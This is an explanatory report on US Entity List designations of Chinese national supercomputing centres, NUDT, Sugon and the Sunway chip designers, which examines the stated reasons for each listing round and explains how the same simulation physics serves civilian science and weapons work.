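# US Export Listings of Chinese Supercomputing Centres and Their Military Ties

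## Supercomputers, China's national centres and US export controls

China's national supercomputing centres are state-backed sites that sell or grant time on very large computers to universities, companies and government agencies. Between 2015 and 2021 the United States put seven of them on its Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that may receive items under US export control only with a licence. In the same rounds it listed the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a Chinese military university that builds supercomputers, and the firms and institutes that develop China's supercomputer chips. The United States said it made these listings because the machines are used in weapons work. In October 2022 it added a licence requirement on certain goods bound for any supercomputer in China, whoever owns it.

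### Counting a supercomputer's speed

A supercomputer consists of many processors joined by a network fast enough for them to work together on one problem. The network matters as much as the processors. A weather model, for example, divides the atmosphere into boxes and assigns each processor a block of them. At every time step, a processor needs updated values from neighbouring blocks, and if those arrive late it sits idle.

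Engineers measure a supercomputer's speed in floating-point operations per second. These operations are additions and multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. A petaflop is 10^15 of them per second, and an exascale machine performs 10^18. The common benchmark is Linpack, a program that solves a dense system of linear equations, in which nearly every equation contains nearly every unknown. The TOP500 has ranked the world's 500 fastest computers by their best Linpack result twice a year since June 1993, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

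TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* sets the operation count for solving n equations in n unknowns at 2/3 n³, plus smaller terms of order n². A machine's speed is that count divided by its running time. With ten million unknowns, the count is about 6.7 × 10^20. The Chinese machine Tianhe-2 reached 33.86 petaflops on Linpack in 2013, so a problem of that size would have taken it about five and a half hours. The runner-up, Titan at Oak Ridge in the United States, reached 17.59 petaflops, according to *The LINPACK Benchmark* by the software company MathWorks.

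TOP500 gives two speeds for each machine. Rmax is the best measured Linpack rate, and Rpeak is the theoretical maximum, which no real program reaches. (The legal definition of a supercomputer in the 2022 rule uses the theoretical figure.)

Both numbers refer to double precision, or 64-bit arithmetic. A 64-bit number carries about 16 significant decimal digits, and a 32-bit, or single-precision, number about seven. The extra digits matter because simulations of physical systems constantly subtract large numbers that are almost equal. In a gas simulation, for example, the difference in pressure between neighbouring cells drives the flow. If two cells have pressures of 1,000,000.1 and 1,000,000.0, a computer using 32-bit numbers has to store the first as 1,000,000.125, because such numbers are 0.0625 apart near one million. The calculated difference is then 0.125 instead of 0.1, an error of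 25 per cent. In 64 bits the error is less than one part in a billion. A simulation may feed its results back in for millions of time steps, and small errors grow if the system is unstable.

Most AI training can use much less precise numbers, often of 16 bits or fewer. Many AI accelerators (chips such as graphics processors, built for large amounts of parallel arithmetic) therefore run far faster at low precision than at 64 bits, so a petaflop figure means little unless the precision is also given. TOP500's rules bar programs that compute at lower precision and then refine the answer, as well as programs that emulate floating-point arithmetic in software.

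### Three families of builders

In *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the Entity List, identified NUDT, the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology and the company Sugon as three leaders of China's exascale effort. Each has its own chip designers.

NUDT, in Changsha, builds the Tianhe machines. It used American multicore processors, boards and coprocessors (extra chips that take over the heavy arithmetic) for TianHe-1A and TianHe-2, BIS wrote in *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015). Phytium, which belongs to the state-owned conglomerate China Electronics Corporation, designs chips for the Tianhe family. It delivered 1.5 million processors in 2020, up from 200,000 the year before, and about 80 per cent went to government clients, Caixin reported in *U.S. Adds Seven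 Chinese Supercomputing Companies to Trade Blacklist* (2021). Most of these processors must have gone into ordinary computers rather than supercomputers.

The Jiangnan Institute, which the Chinese military owns, is behind the Sunway machines. Two chip designers are connected to it, as their names show. "Sunway" is the English rendering of Shenwei, and the US entries list "Shenwei Micro" as an alias of the Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center and "Chengdu Shenwei Technology" as an alias of Sunway Microelectronics. The best-known Sunway machine, Sunway TaihuLight, became the world's fastest supercomputer in 2016. It was the first to take that rank without any US technology, according to *US Commerce Department Places 7 Chinese Supercomputing Centres/ Companies on Entities List*, a digest of press reports by the Indian think tank CCAS. By the middle of the decade, China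 also had another line of supercomputers that relied on American processors.

Sugon is a server manufacturer with offices in Beijing and Tianjin. Its entry lists nine aliases, including its older name, Dawning. English writers usually call its chip affiliate Hygon, but the US notice uses "Higon" and "Hygon" for different firms. "Higon" is the parent, in which Sugon held a majority stake in 2019. "Hygon" is an alias of a company below it, Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit, which designs x86 server chips (x86 is the design that Intel and AMD processors share). Higon also had a substantial share in another chip company, Chengdu Haiguang Microelectronics Technology, through a second joint venture. Both spellings come from the Chinese *Haiguang*.

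### The seven centres

The two Tianhe machines in the 2015 notice were at the centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin, and TaihuLight is at the centre in Wuxi. BIS named no machine when it listed the other three centres (Jinan, Shenzhen and Zhengzhou) in *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021). A listing applies to the organisation and covers any computer it runs, including one it installs later.

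The four centres listed in the 2021 round are nonprofit public institutions that do supercomputing research, according to Caixin. The Jinan centre is also called the Shandong Computing Center, and the Shenzhen centre is also called the Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center. The addresses in the US entries suggest close relations with universities. BIS gave the Guangzhou centre's address as Sun Yat-sen University. At Zhengzhou University, it listed a whole floor of one building and, separately, a room in the Institute of Drug Research. A campus address doesn't show who funds a centre or who decides on access to it, and neither the US notices nor Caixin broke down the centres' funding between the central government, the cities and the universities.

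### How the Entity List works

Most US export controls depend on the technical features of the goods, but the Entity List restricts exports based on who the customer is. BIS may add an organisation when there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it has taken part in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This precautionary standard is considerably weaker than proof in court, which matters when using the listings as evidence.

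For all the centres and builders here, the licence requirement covers every item subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of civilian and dual-use goods, software and technology. An American-made office printer needs a licence, as does a processor. The requirement applies whether the listed body is the purchaser, an intermediary or the final user, and it covers resale within China as well as shipments from abroad. Sellers cannot use licence exceptions, which are standing permissions in the EAR to make certain shipments without applying for a licence. The current regulation from the Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a narrow exception for aviation safety, but only for listed Indian and Pakistani organisations.

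Under a licence requirement, exporters can still apply to supply a listed entity, and their chances depend on the review policy in its entry. The four 2015 entries began with case-by-case review, in which officials weigh each application on its merits. The 2019 and 2021 entries carry a presumption of denial, which means officials refuse a licence unless there is a strong reason to grant it. NUDT's entry, which BIS revised in 2019, also carries this presumption.

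The End-User Review Committee makes the listing decisions. Its members come from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee adds an entry by majority vote but removes or modifies one only by unanimous vote, so a single department can block a centre's removal at this level. Under the full text of the procedure, which the customs reference site CustomsMobile reprints as *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a department that loses a vote can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board and finally to the President. Neither of those two boards has to be unanimous. A listed organisation may also request removal in writing, and the committee must regularly review whether the criteria for each listing still apply.

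The committee's vote to add an organisation to the list takes effect only when the Commerce Department publishes the entry. *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (Reuters, June 2026) reported that the committee had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies in 2025, but that the administration had held back publication to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. An organisation's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that US officials have no concerns about it.

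Export listings also leave a gap for subsidiaries. A legally separate subsidiary has traditionally escaped its parent's listing unless BIS named it too, as the National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* explains. For example, the US listed the server maker Inspur in 2023, but American firms including Intel and IBM soon resumed business with its subsidiaries, and BIS listed six of those subsidiaries in March 2025, according to TechRepublic's *China’s AI Ambitions Curbed as US Cracks Down on Military-Linked Tech Firms*. In September 2025 BIS issued an Affiliates Rule that would cover any foreign company in which listed parties own 50 per cent or more. It then suspended the rule as part of a trade truce with China, and the suspension now runs to 10 January 2027, according to the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026).

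The last gap was in controls on goods made outside the United States. In 2021 a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Phytium could still buy chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, after its listing because those chips were not subject to the EAR. BIS dealt with this in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) by adding footnote 4 to 28 existing entries. Footnote 4 applies a foreign direct product rule, which extends US control to certain goods that foreign factories make with US technology, software or equipment. BIS reasoned that ordinary controls would miss many supercomputer parts because they are made outside the United States, even though they depend on American technology. The 28 entries covered all 16 organisations from the three earlier rounds and 12 others, including the AI company SenseTime and the Harbin Institute of Technology.

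| In force from | Organisations or goods | Licence requirement and review policy |
|---|---|---|
| 18 February 2015 | NUDT; the national centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin | All items subject to the EAR; case-by-case review |
| 24 June 2019 | Sugon; Higon; Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit; Chengdu Haiguang Microelectronics Technology; the Jiangnan Institute. NUDT's entry gains an alias and four addresses | All items subject to the EAR; presumption of denial |
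| 8 April 2021 | The national centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou; Phytium; Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center; Sunway Microelectronics | All items subject to the EAR; presumption of denial |
| 21 October 2022 | Certain items for any supercomputer in China | Licence for that end use; presumption of denial in most cases |
| 21 October 2022 | Footnote 4 for 28 listed organisations, among them all 16 above | Licence requirement extends to more foreign-made goods |

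A proposed international cap on AI accelerators would limit how many of these chips anyone may make, hold or join in one cluster. A proposed scientific exemption would let research machines exceed the cap or fall outside it. Applying the exemption would require a way to decide whether supercomputers at centres like those in Guangzhou and Wuxi count as research machines.

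## What the United States said in its listings of 2015, 2019 and 2021

BIS publishes its reasons for a listing in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. For the 16 organisations listed in 2015, 2019 and 2021, those reasons take up only a few paragraphs. Outsiders can check some of them, such as who owns a company, but others are stated only as beliefs held by US officials.

### 2015: nuclear explosive activities

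In February 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained in two sentences why it was listing NUDT and the centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. The first was about the American parts in TianHe-1A and TianHe-2, and the second stated that the two machines "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". The Bureau did not say who held this belief, how confident they were, or which weapons organisation used the machines. It also did not link either machine to a particular centre, so a reader cannot tell from the notice what any one centre had done.

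"Nuclear explosive activities" is a legal term. Section 744.2(a) of the EAR (eCFR, *Control Policy*) defines it to include research on, and the development, design, manufacture, construction, testing and maintenance of, a nuclear explosive device or its components. The government last amended this section in August 2014, so the same definition applied when BIS used the phrase six months later. A program that predicts how a part of a warhead ages would fall under it.

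The same section already required a licence from any exporter who knew that goods for China would go into such work, but a processor vendor could honestly say it did not know what its customer calculated. From 18 February 2015, the listing required a licence for a sale to the Guangzhou centre regardless of what the seller knew or believed about the centre's work.

BIS listed the four organisations under section 744.11, the general provision on activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, rather than under the nuclear section. It used the nuclear section's definition only to describe its concern. Section 744.11 gives five examples of such activities, and BIS cited two of them for everyone in the 2015 notice: support for terrorists, and conduct that risks breaking the export rules. The notice also covered seven people and firms in Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates that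 BIS connected with the Haqqani Network, a designated terrorist organisation, and BIS surely meant the terrorism example for them. The other example, the risk of breaking export rules, must then apply to the four Chinese organisations, but it is an odd fit for an allegation about nuclear weapons. The five examples are only illustrative, though, and none mentions nuclear weapons design.

In 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the four Chinese organisations case-by-case review and the other seven, among them a tyre dealer in Al Ain, a presumption of denial. The review policy is a poor guide to how strong the evidence was or whether officials doubted the nuclear claim. BIS was then also applying case-by-case review to the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), the complex that develops China's nuclear weapons. CAEP has been on the list since 1997, and BIS did not tighten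 its entry until June 2020. Some old entries have kept the milder policy even longer. The University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, which BIS listed in 2012, still had case-by-case review in July 2026.

### 2019: Sugon, the Jiangnan Institute and an alias

In June 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security gave a separate reason for listing each organisation. It wrote that Sugon "has publicly acknowledged a variety of military end uses and end users" of its computers. It placed the Jiangnan Institute under the 56th Research Institute of the Chinese military's General Staff and said the institute's mission was to support military modernisation. These claims are much better than the one from 2015 because someone without a security clearance can test them, for example by checking whether Sugon made such an acknowledgement.

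These claims are also about customers and owners, and BIS did not say what the computers had calculated. It named none of Sugon's military users and did not allege that a Sugon machine had simulated a nuclear weapon.

BIS determined that Sugon and the Jiangnan Institute "are involved" in activities contrary to US interests, but it found only that Higon and the two Chengdu Haiguang companies "pose a significant risk of being or becoming involved". It based this finding on Sugon's control of Higon and Higon's stakes in the other two. BIS did not allege that any of the three had made a military sale, so their listings are hardly evidence of military use.

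The most concrete conduct described in the 2019 notice is that of NUDT, which was already on the list. BIS wrote that NUDT had continued to procure items since 2015 under the name Hunan Guofang Keji University, using four addresses that were not on the list. The alias was easy to see through, since *guofang keji* is Chinese for "national defence technology" and all four addresses are in Kaifu, the Changsha district where BIS had originally located NUDT. Still, an exporter who searched the list for the exact name and street on an order form would have found nothing.

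BIS had expected something like this in 2015, when it justified acting without warning partly on the ground that the organisations might otherwise "set up additional aliases" or change addresses. The alias purchases are the only act in the three notices that a listed body allegedly committed after its listing. BIS did not say what NUDT bought, who sold it, whether any of it went into a Tianhe machine, or whether the sellers had broken the law. The purchases are decent evidence that NUDT got around the controls, but very little evidence of what its computers were for.

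The explanatory text of the 2019 notice describes the revision to NUDT's entry as adding one alias and four locations. The table that amends the regulation also replaces NUDT's case-by-case review with a presumption of denial, and BIS gave no reason for this anywhere. When BIS made the same change to CAEP's entry a year later, it announced the change in that notice's explanatory text. The NUDT change could have been a deliberate tightening or a drafting error that became law. The 2019 notice did not change the entries of the Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin centres.

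### From "activities" to "simulation"

The 2019 notice also restated why NUDT had been on the list since 2015, but not in a way that matches the original. The 2019 version said NUDT's supercomputers were "believed to support nuclear explosive simulation and military simulation activities".

The 2019 wording is narrower in one respect. "Nuclear explosive activities" includes manufacturing and physical testing, which nobody does on a computer, while "simulation" refers to the part of weapons work that a supercomputer can do. If BIS meant simulation all along, the 2019 wording is more accurate.

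The second half of the phrase, however, is far broader, and BIS had not mentioned military simulation in 2015. The term could cover the airflow around a fighter aircraft, the sonar echo of a submarine or a war game, and a machine could simulate all of these without working on a nuclear problem. Yet BIS presented the combined phrase as its reason for the 2015 listing. Perhaps BIS was summarising an internal file that had contained both claims from the start, or perhaps the case against NUDT had grown and BIS added the later material to its account of the earlier decision. The published record doesn't settle the question. The safe course for anyone citing these listings is to attribute the nuclear claim to 2015 and the broader military claim to 2019, and to keep the word "believed" in both, as BIS did.

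### 2020: the weapons laboratory's institutes

In June 2020, BIS listed ten organisations that it described as owned by, operated by or directly affiliated with CAEP. This was the closest BIS came to linking computational science to nuclear weapons, but the round included none of the national centres. Some of the ten do scientific research, including the Beijing Computational Science Research Center, the Peac Institute of Multiscale Science in Chengdu, and the Center for High Pressure Science and Technology Advanced Research (HPSTAR). Others are trading companies.

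The ground for listing here was affiliation, which can be partly checked against the addresses in the notice. Four of the ten entries, all commercial firms, give 64 Mianshan Road in the city of Mianyang as an address, as does CAEP's own entry. The addresses are less useful for the research institutes. The Beijing Computational Science Research Center and HPSTAR are listed in buildings 9 and 8 of the same Beijing technology park, which suggests a connection between the two but doesn't by itself link them to Mianyang.

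BIS wrote that the ten entities had procured American goods for activities contrary to US interests, and then gave the link to CAEP. It did not claim that the Beijing centre had run weapons codes. Because of that link, a scientist at the centre who publishes on ordinary physics would still work for a listed organisation.

CAEP's aliases on the list include the Southwest Computing Center and the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics in Beijing. The US government has therefore publicly identified both the organisation that develops China's warheads and the parts of it that, judging by their names, do the calculations. But CAEP does not appear in the 2015, 2019 or 2021 notices. If its institutes had been running jobs on TianHe-1A, BIS would most naturally have cited that, though it may well have known of such jobs and kept quiet to protect a source. Either way, the public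 case for nuclear work at the national centres lacks its most important part, a named weapons user.

### 2021: seven organisations and an "and/or"

In April 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security again gave a shared reason for its listings, this time for seven organisations. It wrote that the centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou and the three chip designers had procured US-origin items for activities contrary to US interests, specifically support for China's "military actors, its destabilizing military modernization efforts, and/or its weapons of mass destruction" programmes.

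Because of the "and/or", an organisation fits this description if it supported any one, any two or all of the three, and BIS did not indicate which of the seven possible combinations applied to whom. The wording would be true if the Wuxi centre were running warhead simulations. It would also be true if a centre had only sold some computing time to a military hospital for screening drugs, since a military hospital is presumably a military actor. BIS made an accusation of nuclear weapons work about two named machines in 2015, and for the four centres of 2021 it left nuclear work open as one possibility. The notices therefore do not support the claim, sometimes made, that the United States has accused all seven national centres of nuclear weapons work.

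BIS based the 2021 listings on procurement of American goods but named no product or computer. The omission is most puzzling for the Wuxi centre, whose TaihuLight computer is known for reaching the top of the world ranking without US technology. The centre may have bought American storage, software or equipment for other machines.

BIS also found that the seven were "engaging in or enabling" the activities in question. It probably included "enabling" to cover the chip designers, since a company like Phytium sells processors and others decide what to run on them. Read broadly enough, the word would cover most suppliers to a military user.

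### What BIS has to prove, and to whom

All these rounds were governed by the standard of "specific and articulable facts", where "articulable" means that officials could state the facts if they had to. The standard does not require officials to state them publicly, and they mostly did not do so in 2021.

The United States can list an organisation that has not done anything, because a significant risk of future involvement is enough. In the version of the rule in force in July 2026, that risk may come from circumstances outside the organisation's control, for instance when its government keeps preventing American inspectors from checking how the organisation uses exported goods.

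BIS publishes no draft before a listing and takes no comments on it. In 2015 it justified this by citing an exemption in US administrative law for military and foreign affairs, and by arguing that a warning would give the organisations time to stock up on American goods. By 2019 it no longer needed to argue the point and cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in which Congress had exempted such rules from notice and comment. All three notices allowed goods already on their way to a listed customer to be delivered.

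None of the notices cites a contract, a document or a witness as evidence of what the machines do. Readers often assume, reasonably, that the notices rely on classified intelligence. When the 2015 notice also took a German company name, SATCO GmbH, off the list, BIS explained that removals involve a review of public and non-public sources, including classified information, and that national security prevented it from publishing the details. The committee presumably uses the same kinds of material when it adds an organisation, although BIS did not say so about NUDT and the centres.

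BIS listed the name SATCO in December 2013 as part of a procurement ring that violated US sanctions. The listing harmed an unrelated company of the same name, which asked for the entry to be removed. BIS found that no SATCO GmbH legally existed in Bremen, where the entry had located the firm, and it had no evidence that the ring had used the name since. It deleted the entry after 14 months.

The company could win because the dispute was about identity, which documents can settle. A supercomputing centre would have a much harder time. It may write to the committee under section 744.16 of the EAR, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the answer is the "final agency action" on the request. BIS estimates that preparing a request takes 15 hours. But the centre would have to refute a belief about its users without knowing the basis for it. Each of the four centres listed in 2021 would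 also have to do so without knowing which of the three activities it was accused of.

The committee has access to intelligence, and one of its members is the Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories and employs people who can judge what a warhead calculation requires. But a listing needs only a majority, the notices do not record how each department voted, and the US government is a rival of China's in the technology at issue. The 2015 claim therefore seems to deserve real weight as the statement of an informed but interested party. The 2021 claim deserves less, mainly because it contains almost nothing definite about Jinan or Shenzhen, even if it is entirely true.

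### 2025 and 2026: suppliers, subsidiaries and a suspended rule

BIS listed more supercomputer makers in March 2025, on a day when it listed about 80 companies and institutes, more than 50 of them in China, according to Reuters' *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units*. The supercomputing entries in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) are the six Inspur subsidiaries and four companies that had manufactured for Sugon: Nettrix, Suma Technology, Suma-USI Electronics and Henan Dingxin. All ten received footnote 4 and a policy of denial, which is stricter than the presumption of denial applied in 2019 and 2021.

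BIS accused the Inspur subsidiaries of helping their parent develop supercomputers for military use, especially by acquiring American items for projects of "the Chinese government and/or military". Here too, the "and/or" wording covers civilian government projects, such as a supercomputer for weather forecasting.

BIS's reason for listing the four Sugon suppliers begins with their part in developing Chinese exascale machines, which it described as able to process vast amounts of data and conduct large-scale simulations. That description fits every exascale machine, whatever its purpose. BIS also said that the four had given Sugon significant manufacturing capacity and that the technology served the Chinese military, but it attached footnote 4 expressly because of their involvement in exascale development. The 2015 complaint was about what two machines were being used for, and ten years later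 helping to build a sufficiently powerful machine had become part of the complaint.

In its 2025 notice, BIS also changed its stated reasons for listing Sugon, much as it had done for NUDT in 2019. In 2019 BIS had reported that Sugon acknowledged military users. In 2025 it said it had listed the company in 2019 "for building supercomputers used by military end users" and for supporting China's destabilising military modernisation. The phrase about destabilising modernisation comes from the 2021 notice and is not in the 2019 one. BIS had moved from an allegation about Sugon's customers to a finding about military power without publishing any new facts about the company.

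Listing subsidiaries one by one is slow, as the Inspur case had shown, and BIS tried to make it unnecessary with the Affiliates Rule of September 2025. Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) summarises the rule's 50 per cent threshold as counting shares held "directly or indirectly, individually or in aggregate". If Sugon held 30 per cent of a firm and Inspur 25 per cent, the rule would cover the firm because their combined share would be 55 per cent. The rule also applies through chains of ownership. BIS had to name Higon and Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit separately in 2019, but the rule would have covered both through Sugon if there was a majority stake at each step. Whether it covered Chengdu Haiguang Microelectronics would have depended on the exact size of Higon's "substantial" share. An exporter who could not find out such a figure would have had to resolve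 the doubt or apply for a licence before shipping.

The Affiliates Rule lasted about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) gives no substantive reason for the latest delay, as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The suspension now ends on the same day as the US-China trade truce, which the two governments extended in September 2026. Under the truce, the United States suspends the Affiliates Rule and China suspends export restrictions on rare earths, a group of metals that electronics manufacturers need.

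The truce did not change the listings themselves. Cassidy Levy Kent pointed out that existing Entity List restrictions stay in effect during the suspension. Neither the March 2025 notice nor the November 2026 rule altered any of the 16 earlier entries. In July 2026, for example, Phytium's entry still carried footnote 4 and a presumption of denial, and it cited only decisions from 2021 and 2022.

### China's objection

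The Chinese government maintains that the United States overstretches the concept of national security to hold back Chinese companies and institutions that compete with American ones. How far do the notices support this claim?

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List*, the list began in February 1997 to tell exporters which organisations might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction, and the grounds have since widened to anything contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. The grounds for the supercomputing listings widened in a similar way, from a nuclear claim about two machines to military "actors" and then to exascale development. The licence requirement is also very broad, covering a whole centre and every American product it might buy, when the concern could be a handful of users.

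China can also argue that the United States traded the Affiliates Rule for access to minerals, and so can hardly call the rule indispensable to security. Washington could reply that rare earths matter to security too, and that it gave up an extension of the list but kept the list itself.

The objection that the United States stretched the concept of national security is much weaker against some of the entries. Nuclear weapons are central to national security, so the 2015 listings fit the concept if the claim behind them is true. NUDT is a military university and the Jiangnan Institute belongs to the military, and it is quite ordinary for a state to refuse to supply a rival's armed forces. BIS could also rely on Sugon's own acknowledgement that it had military customers. For the CAEP institutes, critics would have to argue that the United States should sell to affiliates of a nuclear weapons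 laboratory when their research is civilian. That is a respectable position on scientific exchange, but it is a different objection.

China does not reject such lists in principle. In April 2025 it put 16 US entities on its own export control list and barred sales of dual-use goods to them. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported that in November 2026 China extended its suspension of that measure by two months. Even under the suspension, Chinese exporters must apply to the Ministry of Commerce, which reviews each application and licenses those that meet its requirements. In practice this looks much like the case-by-case review that BIS gave the Tianhe centres in 2015.

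Judging by the published listings, China's complaint is strongest for the centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, which are public institutions that BIS listed without naming a machine, a purchase or a military user. BIS may have had excellent reasons, but it has not published enough for China or anyone else to tell.

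## Why the same machines and programs serve science and weapons

None of the BIS notices describes a calculation that a Chinese supercomputer performed. Such a description might not have shown whether the work was military, because weapons designers and civilian scientists solve largely the same equations, often with the same programs. O'Keeffe (2019), in *U.S. Targets China's Supercomputing Push With New Export Restrictions*, called supercomputing integral to the development of nuclear weapons, encryption and missile defence. Research on stars, spacecraft and reactor metals depends on it just as much.

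Most users of a simulation program never change its solver, the part that does the arithmetic. They supply input files that describe an object's shape, the properties of its materials and the starting conditions, and whether a calculation is military depends mostly on what is in those files.

### Stars, fusion and nuclear explosions

In an exploding star, a fusion experiment and a nuclear weapon, very hot matter flows like a fluid at high speed. Programs for all three build on the Euler equations, which state that a compressible fluid conserves mass, momentum and energy. *Astrophysical Validation* (2018) gives them as the equations that FLASH solves, a program that the University of Chicago developed for astrophysics. The first of them is

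∂ρ/∂t + ∇·(ρ**v**) = 0

where ρ is the density and **v** the velocity. It means that the density in a fixed box can fall only if matter flows out. Momentum has three components, so there are five equations in all, but they contain six unknowns: density, energy, pressure and the three components of velocity. The missing relation is the equation of state, which gives a material's pressure at a given density and energy. For a thin gas it is a one-line formula. For complex materials such as plutonium, scientists combine experiments and calculations into a table, according to the National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023), a study of computing for the US nuclear weapons programme.

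Radiation also carries energy in these systems, so the program has to follow X-rays or particles such as neutrons. It tracks their directions and energies at every point, which adds three dimensions to the problem. If a program distinguishes 100 directions and 50 energy bands, it stores 5,000 numbers per cell for the radiation and only about five for the flow. Lawrence Livermore, one of the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, told the National Academies that its flow codes need 20,000 to 100,000 operations per cell per time step, and that one type of radiation calculation needs 2 to 12 million.

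More than 4,900 scientists use the program FLASH, and they have published over 1,300 papers with it, according to *Validation of FLASH for magnetically driven inertial confinement fusion target design* (2025). Developers have added features for inertial confinement fusion, in which lasers or electrical pulses squeeze a small capsule of fuel until its nuclei fuse. That work was linked to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, but Pacific Fusion, a private energy company, also needs this kind of program to design its targets. *Code-to-Code Comparison and Validation of the Radiation-Hydrodynamics Capabilities of the FLASH Code* (2020) compared FLASH with Livermore's program HYDRA on one experiment in which a laser heated an aluminium target.

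An astrophysicist's program solves equations related to those in a weapons code, but it is not a finished weapons code. Government laboratories have written radiation codes for sensitive fields such as weapons simulation, and most academics cannot use several of them, according to *Gray Radiation Hydrodynamics with the FLASH Code for Astrophysical Applications* (2017). The open alternative in that paper simplifies the problem considerably by treating radiation of all energies together.

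The data that a weapons user adds take up very little space. Livermore's flow codes load 20 to 160 megabytes of equation-of-state tables, and its radiation codes load up to 300 megabytes of nuclear data. One of its large runs used 104 terabytes of memory, over 200,000 times the combined size of the largest of these tables and nuclear data. An administrator who monitored only processor use would have no reason to notice the added data.

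### Airliners, space capsules and missiles

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how air flows past a vehicle. They add friction and heat conduction to the Euler equations. Turbulence makes them hard to solve because the smallest eddies are far too small to compute for a whole aircraft. The fastest methods average over all the eddies, while slower ones compute the large eddies and estimate the effect of the small ones. Airliner and missile engineers choose from the same methods.

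However, simulating a hypersonic missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, differs in some ways from simulating an airliner. The air around an airliner behaves as an ordinary gas, but at high hypersonic speeds it becomes so hot that its molecules break apart, and the program needs extra equations for the chemistry. The missile's surface may also burn away, changing its shape in flight.

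A space capsule returning to Earth is a much closer match for a warhead. The National Academies calculate that a satellite in low orbit has a kinetic energy of about 3 × 10^7 joules per kilogram, half the energy needed to vaporise carbon, and that a warhead's re-entry vehicle can approach that figure. Capsule engineers therefore need to model hot-gas chemistry and heat-shield erosion as much as missile engineers do. The shape, speed and flight path differ, but users set all three in the input files.

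Neither group has enough computing power to avoid approximations. Sandia estimates that fully calculating how turbulence starts on a re-entry vehicle during one thousandth of a second of flight would take about three days on a 50-exaflop machine. That machine would be roughly 20 times as fast as the best computers of 2026.

### Antennas and stealth

Radio waves obey Maxwell's equations, which describe how electric and magnetic fields generate each other. Antenna engineers solve these equations to find out where a transmitter's energy goes, and stealth designers solve them to find out how much of a radar pulse an aircraft reflects back to the receiver. The wave starts at the antenna in the first case and arrives from outside in the second, but in both cases the program computes the currents on a surface and the waves those currents emit.

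One standard method divides the surface into small patches and treats the current on each as an unknown. Every current affects all the others, so the equations form a dense linear system, the type of problem the Linpack benchmark uses.

The patches have to be about a tenth of a wavelength across. Weather radars on airliners commonly use a wavelength of about 3 centimetres, as do many military radars. At that wavelength, a surface of 100 square metres needs about 11 million patches, which is close to the ten million unknowns in the earlier Linpack example, though engineers have faster methods for problems of this size. A computer that ranks highly on the TOP500 is therefore well suited to radar scattering, whether the user is placing an antenna on an airliner or shaping a bomber. The details a bomber's designer would want to keep secret, its shape and the electrical properties of any coating,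 are input data.

### Materials under pressure and ageing warheads

The pressure at the centre of the Earth is about 360 gigapascals. In its annual report, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) describes measurements at hundreds of gigapascals as crucial to weapons performance, fusion and planetary science. Such measurements are difficult, so scientists fill the gaps with calculations. At the smallest scale, they solve an approximate form of the Schrödinger equation for the electrons to find how atoms attract and repel each other. At a larger scale, they use Newton's second law to calculate the motion of millions of atoms in tiny time steps. The inputs are the kinds of atoms, their arrangement, the temperature and the pressure. A geophysicist would typically enter iron, while a weapons designer would enter plutonium, which is harder to calculate because its 94 electrons interact in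 complicated ways.

Plutonium also damages itself as it ages, because each radioactive decay knocks atoms out of place and leaves behind helium, which can collect in bubbles. Years of neutron bombardment cause comparable damage in reactor metals. A briefing paper by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) describes predictive models that identify age-resistant alloys for nuclear reactors, space science and hypersonic vehicles.

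According to the National Academies, careful analysis has so far found no measurable change in plutonium's properties over decades. So a laboratory can spend a lot of computer time on nuclear weapons without designing a new one.

### A flow simulation, step by step

Suppose an engineer divides the air around a vehicle into 10^11 cells and follows it for 10^6 time steps, and the solver needs 10^4 operations per cell and step. The last figure is realistic. The weapons laboratories reported between about 3,400 and 100,000 for their own flow codes, depending on the code and on how it divides up space. The total is

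10^11 × 10^6 × 10^4 = 10^21 operations.

A 100-petaflop machine can in theory perform 10^17 operations per second. At 5 per cent efficiency it performs 5 × 10^15, so the run takes 2 × 10^5 seconds, or about 2.3 days.

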